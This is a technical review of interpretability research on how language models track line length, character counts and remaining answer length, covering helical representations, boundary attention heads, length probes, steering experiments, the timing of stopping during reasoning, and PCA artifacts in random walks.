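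They found the curve using an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ten of these features respond to the character count, each within its own range, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. For most counts, two of the ten features are active, and mixtures of neighbouring features closely reproduce the whole curve. The team had made little progress in an earlier attempt that used only probes and patching. They had probed for mixtures of position and line width, and had not expected the model to store the width only at newlines.

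A linear probe predicts the count from Haiku's hidden states with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This seems to suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line, but a linear probe would do equally well on many curves. Take a helix whose point for count $n$ is

$$\big(\cos(2\pi n/50),\ \sin(2\pi n/50),\ n/50\big)$$

The points wind around an axis three times as the count goes from 0 to 150, but the third coordinate gives the count exactly, so a probe that uses only this coordinate makes no errors. The probe's success shows only that the curve advances steadily in some direction.

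A straight line would be a poor way for the model to represent counts, partly because neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise. A line with 150 counts would either need very large vectors at one end or have to squeeze the counts together. Normalisation makes this worse because it preserves mainly a vector's direction. If the vector for count $n$ were $(1,n)$, the directions for 1 and 2 would differ by 18°, but those for 149 and 150 would differ by only 0.003°. On a curve, all the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions.

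The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width, and attention compares vectors through dot products. If both numbers lay on a straight line through the origin, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 40 would score 2,000 with a width of 50 and 3,200 with a width of 80, so the score would be higher for the line that is half full. If both lie on a circle, the dot product depends on the angle between them and is greatest when they match.

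### Where the ripples come from

The model could also give every count its own dimension, but that would take 150 dimensions. Using only a few dimensions produces a characteristic pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues explain with a toy model. It starts with 150 vectors of equal length in a 150-dimensional space, arranged in a circle so that each is similar to its neighbours and at right angles to all the others. It then keeps only the five dimensions that best preserve these similarities.

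Since the similarity of two vectors depends only on how far apart they are on the circle, the best dimensions turn out to be waves. The first is constant, the next two are the cosine and sine of a wave that goes round once, and the last two belong to a wave that goes round twice. If all five had equal weight, two vectors separated by an angle $\varphi$ would have the cosine similarity

$$\tfrac15\,(1+2\cos\varphi+2\cos 2\varphi)$$

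One step around the circle is 2.4°, which gives these values:

| Steps apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarity falls below zero and then rises again, so vectors on opposite sides of the circle are slightly alike. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, and the curve has ripples when drawn in three dimensions. They found ringing in Haiku's average vectors, the probes and the ten features. The helix of GPT-2's position vectors has it too. A slight similarity between the vectors for 30 and 105 characters is a side effect of packing many values into a small space and doesn't mean that the model treats these counts alike. The softmax in the attention heads largely suppresses it.

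### Comparing the count with the width

The hidden state at each newline token encodes the width of the line that token ends, on a curve much like the one for the count. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count in the current token's query with the width in an earlier newline's key.

In the residual stream, the vectors for a character count and an equal line width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices rotate the curve of count vectors relative to the curve of width vectors, aligning them with a similarity close to 1. Gurnee and colleagues found almost no such structure in a randomly chosen head of the same layer. The alignment is slightly offset, so each count matches a width a few characters greater. The head therefore attends most strongly to the newline shortly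 before the line is full.

One rotation works for every line width. Suppose that each character corresponds to 2° on a circle and that the head adds 10° to the count. A count of 45 then moves to 100°, the angle for a width of 50, and a count of 75 moves to 160°, the angle for a width of 80. In both cases the best match comes five characters before the limit. On a single circle the match would be very broad, since two counts ten characters apart have a similarity of 0.94. Adding a second circle of the same size that turns three times as fast lowers their overall similarity to 0.72, so the extra dimensions make the match sharper.

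This is a little like the phase alignment in Dräger's linear models, where rotating components trigger EOS when they line up. The angles in those models advance with every step, whereas in Haiku the angle depends on the characters in the line, and the head applies the same rotation at every token.

A single boundary head can't distinguish between some distances. For example, one head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters remaining as with 17, because its response rises and then falls. Haiku therefore uses several heads with different offsets. The outputs of three heads in the same layer add up to a curve in which all the relevant distances are evenly spaced. Two directions capture 92% of the variance in this estimate of the characters remaining.

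It is less clear how the model estimates the line width when earlier lines differ in length. It might use the longest line so far or give more weight to recent lines, but Gurnee and colleagues did not determine which.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

A line with eight characters left has room for " tin" but not for " aluminum", so the model needs to predict the next word before it can decide whether to break the line. Gurnee and colleagues took hidden states from about 90% of the way through the network and averaged them for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token. They found that the hidden states represent these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions.

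This arrangement makes it simple to decide whether to break the line. Let $r$ be the number of characters remaining and $\ell$ the length of the next word, including the space before it. Because the directions are perpendicular, each pair of values is a different point, and the line $\ell=r$ separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In the three dimensions that Gurnee and colleagues used, this boundary is a plane. If the model instead added both numbers along the same direction, it would get 17 both for $r=8$, $\ell=9$ and for $r=9$, $\ell=8$, although only the first case requires a line break.

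When the researchers applied this plane to ordinary hidden states, it separated places where a newline came next from other places with an AUC of 0.91. This means it ranks a random place before a newline above a random other place 91% of the time. Some of the errors arise because the researchers had to use the word that actually followed in place of the one the model predicted.

In the aluminum prompt, one late feature influences the output more than any other. It activates when the next word would not fit, and its two main inputs are a feature for an approaching boundary and a feature for the word "aluminum". It raises the newline's score and lowers the score of "aluminum". Other features do the opposite when a word only just fits.

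Haiku does not seem to use a fully general method, which would move probability to the newline from every word that is too long to fit, not only from the most likely one. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of this when they compared its predictions at the end of a line with those for the same text without newlines. They did not work out how it handles words made of several tokens.

The same counts also help after a line has ended. If a line stops seven characters short of the limit, the next word must have at least seven letters, because a shorter word would have fit. Haiku has features that represent how much room was left.

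### Tests of the account

To test whether the model uses the curve seen in the plot, Gurnee and colleagues removed the count's main PCA directions from the hidden states at one early layer, and compared the effect with removing the same number of random directions. Removing the count's directions made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline, but had little effect elsewhere. Removing the two directions that hold the number of characters remaining had the same effect.

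They also gave the model a false count. At the end of the aluminum prompt they replaced the average vector for the true count of 42 with the average for another count $c$:

$$h' = h-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

They did this in three neighbouring early layers and adjusted the word before "called" to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the hidden state changed whether the model broke the line. Substituting a different number of remaining characters also worked. These experiments show that the code controls the line break in this prompt. The evidence that it matters in other texts comes mainly from the removal experiments, which are less precise.

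Gurnee and colleagues also tested the count with what they call visual illusions. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one instead attend to the string "@@" in records of changes to source code, where it marks the start of a section. If these heads supply the starting point for the count, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, and this disrupted the newline prediction.

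For comparison, the researchers inserted 180 other pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs changed the probability of a newline moderately, and the newline stayed the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly symbols common in code such as ">>" and "}}", had a much greater effect. In general, the more a pair drew attention away from the newlines, the more it affected the prediction. This is only a correlation, but it supports the account because the researchers predicted a specific error from the mechanism. The string also misled the model when they asked it directly which of two texts was shorter.

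### The same curve in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers could not repeat these experiments on it. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a newline where one was due, and trained linear probes to predict the number of characters since the last newline.

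| Model | Newlines predicted (%) | Best layer for the probe | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in top three PCA directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9 | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1 | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8 | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75 (all sizes) | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20 (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8 |

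In the models with good probes, the average hidden states formed smooth curves, usually a clear helix in the first three directions. Individual features again responded to limited ranges of the count. Larger models did not always do better. The largest GPT-2 found only 19.7% of the newlines, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the difference comes from how much wrapped text each model was trained on.

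The table also shows that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a linear probe can read from it. The probe reads the count slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, yet the smaller model predicts far fewer newlines. The probe does poorly on Gemma-3-4B, although models in this family break lines well, so correct line breaks don't require a count that a linear probe can read well.

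Because all the lines had the same maximum width, the curve in these models could represent either the number of characters so far or the number remaining. Sinii and Balagansky also fitted the helix's rotation and found that one turn takes about 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, close to the width of the lines. This could reflect how the models count, but it could also come from PCA, which tends to turn any smoothly changing quantity into waves that fit the range of the data.

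### Training a model towards an ideal helix

If the curve matters for behaviour, improving it should improve the line breaks. Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). They first confirmed that the model uses the region around the curve. At a width of 150, the model's line breaks missed the limit by an average of 7.6 characters. Removing the top three PCA directions at layer 5 raised this error to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had almost no effect.

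They then added a small set of trainable weights to the first six layers and left the original weights unchanged. They trained one version to predict the next token in wrapped text. The other received no feedback on its output. Its training only pulled the average hidden state for each count towards the matching point on an ideal helix, in three directions that probes had identified, and reduced the scatter around these averages. They trained both versions on line widths up to 150 and tested them on widths up to 300.

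| Llama-3.1-8B | Average error (characters) | Fit to the ideal helix ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| trained on the output | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| trained towards the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training the model towards the helix nearly halved its error, although it never learned from correct or incorrect line breaks. With at least five earlier lines available, the model's error was only about 0.4 characters larger than that of the version trained on the output.

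However, the better helix explains little of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied the three helix coordinates from either trained version into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Removing these coordinates from the original model also did little harm at widths up to 150. Training evidently improved other parts of the hidden state that the line break depends on. Copying the 1,024 directions in which the original and helix-trained models differed most, a quarter of the hidden state, recovered 68% of the gain.

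Todd and colleagues also tried other targets with the same training method:

| Target | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| ideal helix in the probes' directions | 7.3 |
| the plain count along one direction | 7.9 |
| the model's own averages, moved slightly apart | 9.0 |
| ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| ideal helix in the top three PCA directions | 13.2 |

A plain count did almost as well as the helix, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the model compute the count more accurately, and only a little from the shape. This would also explain why a helix in random directions helped, because the early layers have to compute the count to place it correctly anywhere in the hidden state. The last result is harder to explain, because the same PCA directions had proved important when the researchers removed them.

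Two further results limit the method's practical value. For counts up to 300, the fit to the ideal helix dropped to 0.34 even in the model trained towards it, because its hidden states don't complete a second turn in these three dimensions. The helix training also slightly lowered scores on other tasks, from 65.4% to 62.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.5% to 49.8% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Ordinary training on the output lowered each score by at most half a point.

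### Counting down to other endings

A mechanism that compares a count with a limit could be useful for more than line breaks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found a very similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a ten-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets of up to ten words, the model's sentences were almost always exactly the right length.

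The model collects the requested length at the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the hidden state at this token with one from a prompt for a shorter sentence. This raised the score of the final word at the point where the shorter sentence should end, but only if they replaced the state at layer 18 or earlier. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the length from this token. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, another in the middle, and the third just before the end, much like Haiku's boundary heads.

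The closing quotation mark of a string stores the string's length for comparison at later tokens, as the newline does for a line. In another experiment, the model read two quoted strings of random letters and digits, both 30, 40 or 50 characters long, and the researchers recorded where it expected a third to end. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the first two closing marks with states from a prompt whose strings were all the same length, between 10 and 24 characters. The model then expected the third string to end at about the shorter length, even though no string in its own prompt was that short. Its predictions were nearly as accurate as if it had read the shorter strings.

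The vectors the heads compare also lie on two matching curves, with the same ringing as in Haiku. For two of the three heads, the vectors match best when the current position equals the stored length. The third also responds to longer lengths, which fits its activity early in the sentence. These results are better evidence of a shared mechanism than a similar PCA plot would be, because they include the comparison between the curves, and because the replacement experiment shows that the stored length matters.

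To find other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where these heads produce the output typical of the last words of a sentence. They found it near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, cells in text tables, and SHA-256 hashes, which are digital fingerprints that always have 64 characters. They picked these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so it is uncertain how much the predictions depend on the heads. An instruction, a format or earlier examples set the length in all these cases, whereas most answers to a user's question have no fixed length to count towards.

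## Does a language model know how much of its answer is left?

A model with no set answer length can at best estimate how much of its answer is left. Merzouk and colleagues used linear probes to look for such an estimate in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B.

They ran the models on seven datasets. Five contain questions in ordinary language: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), trivia (TriviaQA) and problems that require long reasoning (OpenThoughts). The other two are synthetic tasks in which the model must count up to a given number or down from it, so the prompt determines the length of the answer.

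### Two probes and two baselines

One probe predicts the length of the whole answer from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The other predicts how many tokens remain, including the EOS token, from the hidden states at each token of the answer. Both use the states from all layers at once.

An average error of 40 tokens would be impressive if answers ranged from 10 to 1,000 tokens, but not if nearly all of them had between 180 and 260. Merzouk and colleagues therefore compare the probes with two baselines. The constant median predicts the dataset's median remaining count at every token. No other fixed prediction has a lower average error. The countdown starts from the first probe's prediction and subtracts one for each token, without using any later hidden states.

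They illustrate this with a four-token answer to the question "How old is the son?":

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True remaining count | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Constant median | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Countdown | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Probe at every token | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

The countdown falls at the right rate, but its error stays at 5 throughout. The probe's predictions are erratic, rising from 3 to 4 at one point, but they are much closer to the true values. If the probe is also more accurate than the countdown on real answers, the hidden states in the middle of an answer must contain information beyond the initial estimate and the number of tokens written so far.

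### What the prompt reveals

A probe on the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt can partly predict the length of the answer before the model has written any of it. On the natural-language datasets, the probe's error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe's error was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for the median guess.

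Sampling limits how accurate such a prediction can be, because the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers to each GSM8K question, a single answer differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. If that is the best a predictor can do, the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over always predicting the median length. Answer lengths are much less predictable for some prompts. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts and found heavy-tailed length distributions, in which a few responses are far longer than the rest. For this reason, *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) trains its predictor on the median length of several responses instead of the length of a single one.

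Good predictions are also possible without a plan. Merzouk and colleagues fitted a regression that used only the words and length of each GSM8K question. Its error was 50.5 tokens, so these surface features alone gave about half of the probe's improvement.

The other half could still come from a better understanding of the question. *LEAP* (Yan, Zhong and Li, 2026) compared a linear readout of the last prompt token's hidden state with several other predictors, on three models and three datasets of user requests. The rank correlation between predicted and actual lengths was 0.78 to 0.96 for the linear readout, and 0.62 to 0.88 for a predictor that processes the prompt with its own text encoder. The model's hidden state therefore contains information about length that this encoder misses. But a language model with seven or eight billion parameters also understands requests better than most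 encoders do, and it could represent that a request calls for a long explanation without having decided anything about its own answer.

### Revising the estimate

Engineers were the first to read remaining length from the hidden states of large models, because users wait less when a server handles short requests first. In *Don't Stop Me Now*, Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to sort Llama-3-8B's hidden states into ten ranges of remaining length, each about 51 tokens wide. The estimates fluctuated from token to token, so the researchers combined each new estimate with earlier ones, accounting for the true count falling by one per token. The average error was 2.66 times lower than with a separate model given only the prompt.

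Piotrowski, Bystroński and colleagues (2025), in *When Will the Tokens End?*, improved on this by combining eight layers. The average error fell from 15.3 to 9.5 tokens for Gemma-7B and from 27.8 to 25.4 for Llama-3-8B. But most answers had at most 150 tokens, and without a baseline that always predicts the same number, we can't tell how much of the accuracy is due to short answers. The relative errors are also puzzling. The paper gives an average of 0.48% for Gemma, which fits an average error of 9.5 tokens only if some answers ran to almost 2,000 tokens.

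Merzouk and colleagues supply the missing comparison and use a purely linear probe, so the network that reads the hidden state can't do much of the work itself. These are the average errors for Llama, in tokens:

| Dataset | Constant median | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
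| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe beat the constant median. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, came within a token of it in two, and lost by more than a token in five. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, because the countdown is given the exact number of tokens the model has written, whereas the probe can get this number only from the hidden state.

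Hidden states usually contain new information about the ending as the answer goes on. The model might keep an estimate of how much is left and revise it, or the probe might respond to signs of progress in the text, such as a final calculation or the beginning of a summary. Piotrowski and colleagues found that predictions improve towards the end of an answer, which fits both explanations. The current word alone doesn't explain the predictions, since a probe on Qwen3-4B's embeddings did far worse than one on its later layers. But by the middle of the network, a hidden state also reflects much of the preceding text, so the probe could still be relying on such signs.

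The results also apply only to answers that end within 1,024 tokens. For Llama, this limit excluded less than 0.5% of answers on GSM8K, about 15% on MATH, and between 31% and 37.5% on OpenThoughts. The OpenThoughts results therefore omit roughly the longest third of answers, which are probably the hardest to predict.

### Does the same direction work elsewhere?

If a model encoded remaining length the same way across tasks, a probe trained on one dataset should work on others. Merzouk and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if the probe predicted remaining length better than always guessing the new dataset's median. Probes trained on natural language succeeded in 29 of 44 cases, including 10 of the 18 in which the new dataset was synthetic. Probes trained on the counting tasks succeeded in 2 of 28 cases, and in none of the 22 in which the new dataset was natural language.

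This asymmetry makes sense because the number in a counting prompt determines the answer's length. A probe trained on counting tasks can succeed by reading that number, which doesn't help with a trivia question. To succeed on varied questions, the probe has to use a more general signal.

However, a probe can beat a constant guess and still be inaccurate. When Llama counted down, a probe trained on OpenThoughts had an error of 101.0 tokens, compared with 117.8 for always guessing the median and 4.1 for a probe trained on the countdown task. The datasets therefore share some information about length, but most of what makes a probe accurate on one doesn't carry over to another.

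### The jump at "Wait"

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the probe's estimate of the remaining tokens rises when a model writes "Wait", which often begins a correction. They used Qwen3-4B because Llama never wrote the word in its GSM8K answers. "Wait" occurred 55 times in Qwen's 1,287 answers, and the estimate rose there by 72.8 tokens on average, compared with a fall of 0.7 at other tokens in similar positions.

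A linear probe could learn to add about 70 tokens whenever it detects "Wait", because the word tends to appear in long answers with plenty still to come. The increase therefore doesn't establish that the model represents having more work to do. The comparison tokens matched the position and the probe's general accuracy on the answer, but not the word, so they can't rule out this explanation. All 55 cases also came from answers on which the probe did badly. In the example that Merzouk and colleagues show, the estimate rises from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remain.

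Comparing different occurrences of "Wait" could test the simpler explanation, that the probe only detects the word. If that is right, its estimate should rise about as much before a quick check as before a long correction. If the probe tracks upcoming work, the estimate should rise more before the long correction.

### Changing the length of an answer

To see whether the probe's direction affects the model's behaviour, Merzouk and colleagues added it to the residual stream at every token:

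$$h'=h+\alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $w$ is the part of the probe's weight vector for the chosen layer. At layer 24 of Llama's 32 layers, changing $\alpha$ from −8 to +8 raised the mean length of GSM8K answers from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 for the unmodified model. The text remained fairly plausible under the unmodified model, but the answers were not checked for correctness.

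They picked this layer and range after trying three layers. The effect was much less orderly in the other two. At layer 16, a strength of +4 made 67% of answers run to the token limit, and at layer 8 the same strength made answers shorter. They didn't test random directions, so it is uncertain how much the effect depends on this particular direction.

Even a specific effect wouldn't show that the model uses an estimate of its remaining length. If the chance of stopping were the same at every token, lowering the EOS score by 0.22 throughout would raise the mean length from 227 to 283 tokens without changing any such estimate. A vector added at layer 24 could work this way, since only a few layers separate it from the scores.

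Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, had models summarise sentences and trained small neural networks to predict position, counted from the start of the summary. Predictions from the output of the second attention layer were the most accurate, with an $R^2$ usually between 0.94 and 0.99. They then tested each of the 5,120 units of this output in Llama-2-13B separately. The best single unit reached an $R^2$ of only 0.38, so the information is spread over many units.

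Next, they multiplied the activity of the most informative units by a fixed factor while the model wrote. In one example, the unmodified model summarised a news sentence in seven words. Multiplying the ten most informative units by 5 or 10 shortened the summary to six words, while multiplying them by −5 lengthened it to ten words and by −10 to 19. Doing the same to the ten least informative units changed nothing. The steering experiment on GSM8K lacks this kind of control.

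These units encode the number of tokens written, not the number left. Exaggerating the signal may make the model act as if it has written more than it has, so that it ends sooner, while reversing the signal has the opposite effect. This would fit the mechanism that compares a count with a target length. The effect was most consistent when the prompt said how many words to keep, and with less specific prompts positive factors did not shorten the summaries. But Moon and colleagues did not trace how the units affect the EOS score. On newer models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values, the method worked only after fine-tuning on summaries.

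*LARFT* (2026) distinguishes a response's planned length from the length already written by probing the model at the first and last tokens of the response. At the first token, a probe can only find a planned length, since the model has written nothing yet. At the last token, a probe can find how much the model has written, and this count is readable from the second layer onwards. A model can therefore represent accurately how much it has written while representing only roughly how much will follow.

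### How long will the model think?

Reasoning models write out their thinking, which can take thousands of tokens, and end it with a special end-of-thinking token. They then write the answer and end it with EOS.

A model's hidden state at the start of its thinking also partly predicts how long the thinking will be. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the number of thinking tokens from the hidden state at the token that opens the thinking phase. On MATH problems, the correlation between predicted and actual numbers was above 0.8 for several models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters.

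They then averaged these hidden states for each of the five difficulty levels in MATH and subtracted the average for the easiest level from the other four. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities around 0.99, and were larger for harder problems. Adding this direction to the model's activations made the thinking longer, while subtracting it made the thinking shorter and usually lowered accuracy. The length of the answer that followed hardly changed.

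In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, subtracting the direction raised the score of the end-of-thinking token and changed it much more than the scores of EOS or randomly chosen tokens. But Sheng and colleagues obtained the direction by comparing problems of different difficulty, so it may represent difficulty rather than length. A model would think longer about a problem it finds hard even if it had no estimate of how many tokens it would use. Easy but long problems, such as adding fifty small numbers, could help distinguish the two.

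In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) probed hidden states for how far a model had progressed through its thinking phase. They labeled token $j$ of an $N$-token phase with the fraction $j/N$. On mathematics problems, a linear probe on the last layer predicted this fraction well, and a small recurrent network that followed the hidden states over time did better. The fraction alone does not determine how many tokens remain, since token 400 of 800 and token 2,000 of 4,000 both have the label 0.5.

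To test whether the model uses this information, Eisenstadt and colleagues added the probe's direction $\theta$ to the last hidden state at every step. One problem asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. The unmodified model repeatedly expressed doubt in its output and had not finished after 2,048 tokens. With the change, it reached the correct answer, 720, after 806 tokens.

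They describe this as moving the model's internal progress forward. But after the last layer there is little left to compute except the output scores. Leaving out any final normalisation, the new scores are

$$W_y(h+\alpha\theta)=W_yh+\alpha W_y\theta$$

The second term is the same at every step, so the intervention gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. It probably favours words typical of late thinking over words like "Wait". That can make the thinking more decisive whether or not the model uses an estimate of its progress.

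### Having the answer and stopping

A reasoning model often writes down the correct answer long before it stops thinking. *DyCon* (2026) used a language model as a judge to find the first step that contained the correct answer. The median was 33% of the way through the reasoning steps for QwQ-32B and 43% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. An accurate probe for remaining length would therefore have to predict how much checking the model will do after finding the answer, rather than whether it has found it.

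However, the judge has the correct answer and the model doesn't, so later steps that look redundant in hindsight can still be a reasonable check. To separate a signal for remaining length from a signal for having the answer, one could compare hidden states just after the correct answer first appears, in cases with long and short checks ahead. Only the signal for remaining length should differ between these cases.

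Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that models do recognise a good moment to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides this. Their method keeps several partial chains of reasoning at once and returns the first to reach the end-of-thinking token. One version extends the chains whose tokens have the highest average probability so far, and another considers only the probability of the newest token. On 100 MATH problems, a 7-billion-parameter model produced these results:

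| Method | Correct answers | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,126 |
| search by newest token | 79% | 1,712 |
| search by whole chain | 92% | 2,213 |

In the search by whole chain, the end-of-thinking token was usually the top candidate when it appeared, provided the search was wide enough. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is confident about stopping. The experiment shows that short, correct chains exist and that the model's probabilities help to find them. But any search that returns the first chain to finish will favour short chains, and one that keeps only probable chains will favour probable endings. The better accuracy could also come from choosing among several chains, which doesn't require a signal in each chain that the work is done.

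Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) look for such a signal in a single chain in *ThinkBrake*. They first inserted the end-of-thinking token after every sentence and recorded the answer Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave each time. Choosing the best stopping point in hindsight raised accuracy by 8% on average and reduced thinking tokens by 72%. These gains overstate what a model could achieve, because every extra stopping point is another chance to be right by luck. If 50 independent guesses each have a 3% chance of being correct, there is a 78% chance that at least one is correct.

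Their practical method uses only the scores. At the end of each sentence, it compares the end-of-thinking token with the most probable alternative $y$ and stops if

$$\log\frac{p(y)}{p(\text{end of thinking})}\le\tau$$

For the Qwen models, $\tau$ is 0.1, so thinking stops once the end-of-thinking token is at least 90% as probable as the competing token. Under greedy decoding, this is equivalent to adding a small bonus to the token's score at the end of each sentence. On six mathematics and science benchmarks, Qwen3-14B used 15.8% fewer thinking tokens, and its average accuracy went from 81.7% to 82.0%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 26.5% fewer, but its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.7%, and its accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems fell from 76.2% to 62.8%. A high score for the end-of-thinking token is therefore a useful sign that more thinking won't help, but on hard problems it can come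 too early. *The Evolution of Thought* instead tracks the token's rank over time, and reports savings of up to 44% without a loss of accuracy.

Inserting the end-of-thinking token doesn't always end the thinking. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, used two existing methods that cut thinking short once the model's provisional answers seem confident or stable. Two of the four models kept reasoning after the inserted token and later produced a second one in 16% to 34% of responses. The other two did so in less than 3%. On MATH problems, Koh and colleagues found no such cases when one of the affected models produced the token itself. The failures were most common where the method had cut the most thinking, and the more it cut, the longer the extra text tended to be.

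The token is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what came before it. Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens pay too little attention to an inserted end-of-thinking token, so they artificially increased this attention. Of the 99 MATH responses that had continued reasoning after the token, 19% still did so. But accuracy on those 99 also fell, from 91.9% to 79.8%, so in some of them the model had needed the extra reasoning to find the answer.

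## When does a two- or three-dimensional picture of hidden states mislead?

Much of the evidence about position in hidden states began with plots. Newman and colleagues saw stretched clusters, and others saw helices in GPT-2's position vectors and in larger models' representations of character counts. A plot reduces a hidden state from anywhere between a few dozen and several thousand dimensions to two or three, so what it shows depends heavily on the method used to choose the directions, usually PCA.

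### How PCA chooses its axes

PCA starts by subtracting the mean from $n$ hidden states, which gives the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The first principal component, as Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, is the direction of unit length along which the data vary most. The second captures as much of the remaining variance as possible at right angles to the first, and so on. In symbols, the first component is the unit vector $v$ that maximises

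$$\frac1n\sum_{t}(v\cdot x_t)^2=v^\top Cv,\qquad C=\frac1n\sum_t x_tx_t^\top$$

The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $C$. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its component, and dividing it by the sum of all eigenvalues gives the share of variance that the component "explains".

The coordinates in a PCA plot are also the eigenvectors, suitably scaled, of the $n\times n$ table of dot products $x_s\cdot x_t$ between all pairs of states. The plot therefore depends only on how similar the states are to each other, so two processes with the same table give the same picture.

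### A random walk looks like a position code

A random walk has no designed structure. At each step it adds a random vector with a mean of zero:

$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\xi_t$$

In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what PCA does to a random walk when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps.

Independent random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other. If each step has length 1, the dot product of two positions, measured from the starting point, is about the number of steps they share. Positions 30 and 50 share the first 30 steps, so their dot product is about 30. The table of dot products is therefore nearly the same for every random walk.

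The inverse of this table is simple. It has 2 on the diagonal, −1 next to the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, apart from one corner. Multiplying it by a sequence $u_t$ gives $2u_t-u_{t-1}-u_{t+1}$, and for a wave $u_t=\cos(\omega t)$ this equals

$$2(1-\cos\omega)\,u_t$$

So waves are eigenvectors, up to small effects at the ends of the walk. After subtracting the mean, the waves that remain are those that make a whole number $k$ of half-turns over the $n$ steps, with $\omega=\pi k/n$. The eigenvalues of the original table are the reciprocals:

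$$\lambda_k=\frac{1}{2(1-\cos(\pi k/n))}\approx\frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

Since $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}$, component $k$ of a random walk explains $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A two-dimensional plot of the walk thus "explains" 76% of the variance, and a three-dimensional one 83%.

For a walk of 100 steps of length 1, the formula gives these coordinates:

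| Step | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 3.2 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 50 | 0 | −2.3 | 0 |
| 75 | −3.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | −4.5 | 2.3 | −1.5 |

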